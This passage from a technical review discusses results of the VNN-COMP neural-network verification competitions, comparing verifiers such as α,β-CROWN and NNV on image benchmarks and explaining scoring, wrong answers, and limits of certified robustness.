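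The share of unsolved problems doesn't rise with the number of inputs or parameters. It is highest for the two benchmarks with 3,072 inputs, at 36 per cent for CIFAR-100 and 38 per cent for the vision transformers. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled every problem on VGG-16, which has 138 million, and on the generator networks, which have up to 68 million. The perturbations, training methods and rules for selecting problems all differ between benchmarks, so the table can't isolate the effect of image size.

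Every answer on the largest inputs came from an attack. An attack searches for a counterexample using only ordinary runs of the network and its gradients, so it avoids both the coefficient matrices and the loose bounds. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT found counterexamples to all six Collins Aerospace problems, so the benchmark has no true properties for a verifier to prove. No proof in the table is for a network with more inputs than VGG-16.

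The traffic-sign networks, whose convolutional layers round weights or activations to −1 or 1, are fragile too. Nine of the 45 problems have ε = 1, and α,β-CROWN left only two problems unsolved, so at least seven of those nine have counterexamples. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, the attacks in these cases changed each pixel by at most one brightness level.

The vision transformers are small versions made for verification. One divides each 32-by-32 image into only four patches and has two layers, and the other has 16 patches and three layers. They classify about 60 per cent of unmodified images correctly. They also use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training, instead of layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input. The 125 proofs are therefore weak evidence about transformers of ordinary size.

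### What the VGG-16 proofs cover

α,β-CROWN's 17 proofs are the strongest result in the table by image size, but they may say little about attacks on a whole photograph. Because α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems, it must have either proved or refuted each one that perturbs every pixel. The totals don't show which, and the benchmark's description doesn't state ε. A proof for all pixels at a very small ε could be easier than one for a few pixels at a large ε.

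The other tools' results suggest that most of the problems are fairly mild, probably with few unstable neurons because either few pixels could change or ε was small. In 2025, nnenum and PyRAT proved 14 and 13 of the properties, both on the machine without a GPU. If most neurons in the late layers were unstable, even a pass divided into chunks would need an enormous amount of computation for a limit of about 20 minutes.

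A small change in the scene can produce a large perturbation set. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera in an indoor scene moves or turns slightly, and each pixel may take any value between the lowest and highest it reaches during the movement. All 5,376 brightness values can therefore vary. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the 100 properties, but the movements are typically only 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The box of pixel ranges also contains many images that no camera position could produce, so the verifier has to prove more than the application requires.

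### Why the share of solved problems isn't verified accuracy

Verified accuracy is measured over a whole test set, whereas the competition scores answers on selected problems and counts counterexamples and proofs equally, so the two can differ widely. On the CORA benchmark, which uses fully connected networks on small images, α,β-CROWN solved 85 per cent of the 180 problems, but 131 of its answers were counterexamples and only 22 (12 per cent of the problems) were proofs.

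The percentages also depend on which images are selected. For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images for which PGD found an adversarial example and images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the team removed images that plain CROWN could verify, but kept some with known adversarial examples to catch tools that give incorrect results. Images with known adversarial examples made up about 18 per cent of the CIFAR-100 problems.

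Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly. CROWN proves 200 of them robust, an attack succeeds on 250, and 150 remain. If a benchmark uses only those 150 and a stronger verifier proves 75 of them robust, the verifier's success rate is 50 per cent. The verified accuracy over all 1,000 images is (200 + 75)/1,000, or 27.5 per cent. In other cases the verified accuracy could be higher than the success rate, so one can't be converted into the other without knowing which images the benchmark excluded.

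The developers of the CIFAR-100 networks trained them with CROWN's bounds, so these results come from networks that are easier to verify than ordinary ones. The Yolo network had adversarial training and a penalty on large weights. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed both of these benchmarks, along with Tiny ImageNet and the vision transformers, and would have known them better than their competitors did. But removing the images that plain CROWN can verify makes the benchmarks harder for tools based on it.

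The verifier proved 100 of 200 CIFAR-100 problems in the competition, fewer than the 119 to 131 reported in the papers on BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify. The images, hardware or settings may differ, so the lower number doesn't show that the verifier got worse.

### Wrong answers and rounding

NNV's results show how a probabilistic method can rank first in a table of proofs. NNV initially received credit for proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, but α,β-CROWN had credit for counterexamples to 29 of them. These total 219, so the organisers had accepted opposite answers on at least 19 properties.

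The disagreement depended on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. Because of rounding, a network can give the same image slightly different output scores on different hardware, which can change whether the image violates a property. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

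NNV's 171 remaining claims match the number of problems that α,β-CROWN failed to refute. These claims probably came from NNV's conformal prediction method. The same method may also have produced NNV's claimed proofs for 71 of the 72 Yolo problems.

Other tools also made mistakes on image networks. NeuralSAT received penalties for four answers on CIFAR-100 and one on Tiny ImageNet. SoundnessBench tests for false proofs directly, with 50 problems that each have a counterexample designed to be hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, while NeuralSAT returned 12 false proofs and CORA returned 18. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark too, so α,β-CROWN's perfect score is weaker evidence than the other tools' errors.

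Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe stricter rules for counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly inside the perturbation set, and the organisers compute its output with fixed software versions on a CPU. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, tools that claimed a proof lose points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that claimed a proof. Two tools can therefore still score for opposite answers on a borderline problem, but the new rule prevents a correct proof from being marked wrong because of the tolerance.

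### Why problems remain unsolved

The score tables count timeouts, memory errors and inconclusive answers together, so they don't show how often a verifier ran out of memory. Running times and tool descriptions give some indication of the causes.

On Tiny ImageNet, α,β-CROWN found each of its 38 counterexamples in less than 8 seconds, including about 6 seconds of startup. The time limit was 100 seconds, but most of its 137 proofs took less than 25 and only a few took more than 50. Since so few proofs finished close to the limit, slightly more time probably wouldn't have solved most of the 25 remaining problems. At least 24 of those 25 also went unsolved by every other tool. These results are consistent with searches that stall because the bounds are too loose, but they don't rule out memory errors.

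Unsupported layers are another common obstacle. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved any of the Collins Aerospace problems, whose network includes max pooling and a squaring operation. Only α,β-CROWN solved any of the traffic-sign problems. Among the newer tools in 2026, Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and Agate could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input. SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling, returns "unknown" if more than 21,201 inputs vary.

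To reduce memory use, the nnenum team changed its treatment of convolutions in 2026, and Agate's developer used smaller batches for large networks.

### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, ahead of vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it combines α-CROWN-style slopes with zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Its second place shows that a team can now build a competitive verifier quickly from published methods. The final ranking covers many control and tabular problems as well as images, so it doesn't show which tool handles large images best.

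More teams now attempt the larger networks. In 2025, the VGG-16, vision transformer, Yolo and traffic sign benchmarks were all in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had chosen. In 2026 they moved to the regular track. Nine of the 13 tools entered the VGG-16 benchmark that year, while only four had solved any of its problems in 2025. The images did not get larger, and VGG-16 and Collins Aerospace still had by far the most inputs.

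The 2026 competition also included a baseline called SuperSimple. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the problem. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran without a GPU. SuperSimple finished ninth, ahead of four other tools, partly because it entered every benchmark, while nnenum entered 12 and ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, entered 14. Ladner and colleagues include it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. A high score on a benchmark is little evidence of progress on loose bounds if SuperSimple can solve nearly all of it.

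### Object detection and image transmission

A detector has many more outputs than a classifier. The Yolo network divides an image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, which gives 21,125 output values in total. Its designers replaced most of the original YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network to make verification feasible.

The property is also fairly weak. It requires only that, for every permitted image, at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of the 72 problems. The proofs don't rule out false detections elsewhere in the image, so they would not be enough for a car that might brake for an object that isn't there.

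A second detection benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, has only two varying inputs. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both settled all 39 of its problems, proving 11 and finding counterexamples to the other 28. As with the image generators, having few inputs made the problems easier to decide.

Le and colleagues found that existing tools could not verify their image-transmission decoder, which reconstructs CIFAR-10 images from radio signals, because it uses PReLUs and transposed convolutions. PReLUs are ReLUs with a learned slope for negative values, and transposed convolutions enlarge the image. Replacing the PReLUs with ReLUs would have reduced image quality by about 2 decibels, so they extended α-CROWN to PReLUs instead. They replaced each transposed convolution with a step that repeats values to enlarge the image, followed by an ordinary convolution. After retraining, this replacement reduced image quality by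 at most 0.35 decibels.

The number of cases certified depended heavily on how the perturbation was described. With a phase error of up to 10 degrees, Le and colleagues certified 19 cases when each received symbol had its own interval and 192 when all the symbols shared one rotation. The shared rotation needs only two varying inputs, however many symbols the decoder receives. Both results are for decoders trained to be less sensitive to their inputs.

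The resulting guarantees are still loose in practice. In the radio-link tests, the certified bound allowed an average pixel error of 0.128, or about 33 of 255 brightness steps. The reconstructed images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the study supports encoding perturbations compactly but doesn't show that large images can be verified pixel by pixel.
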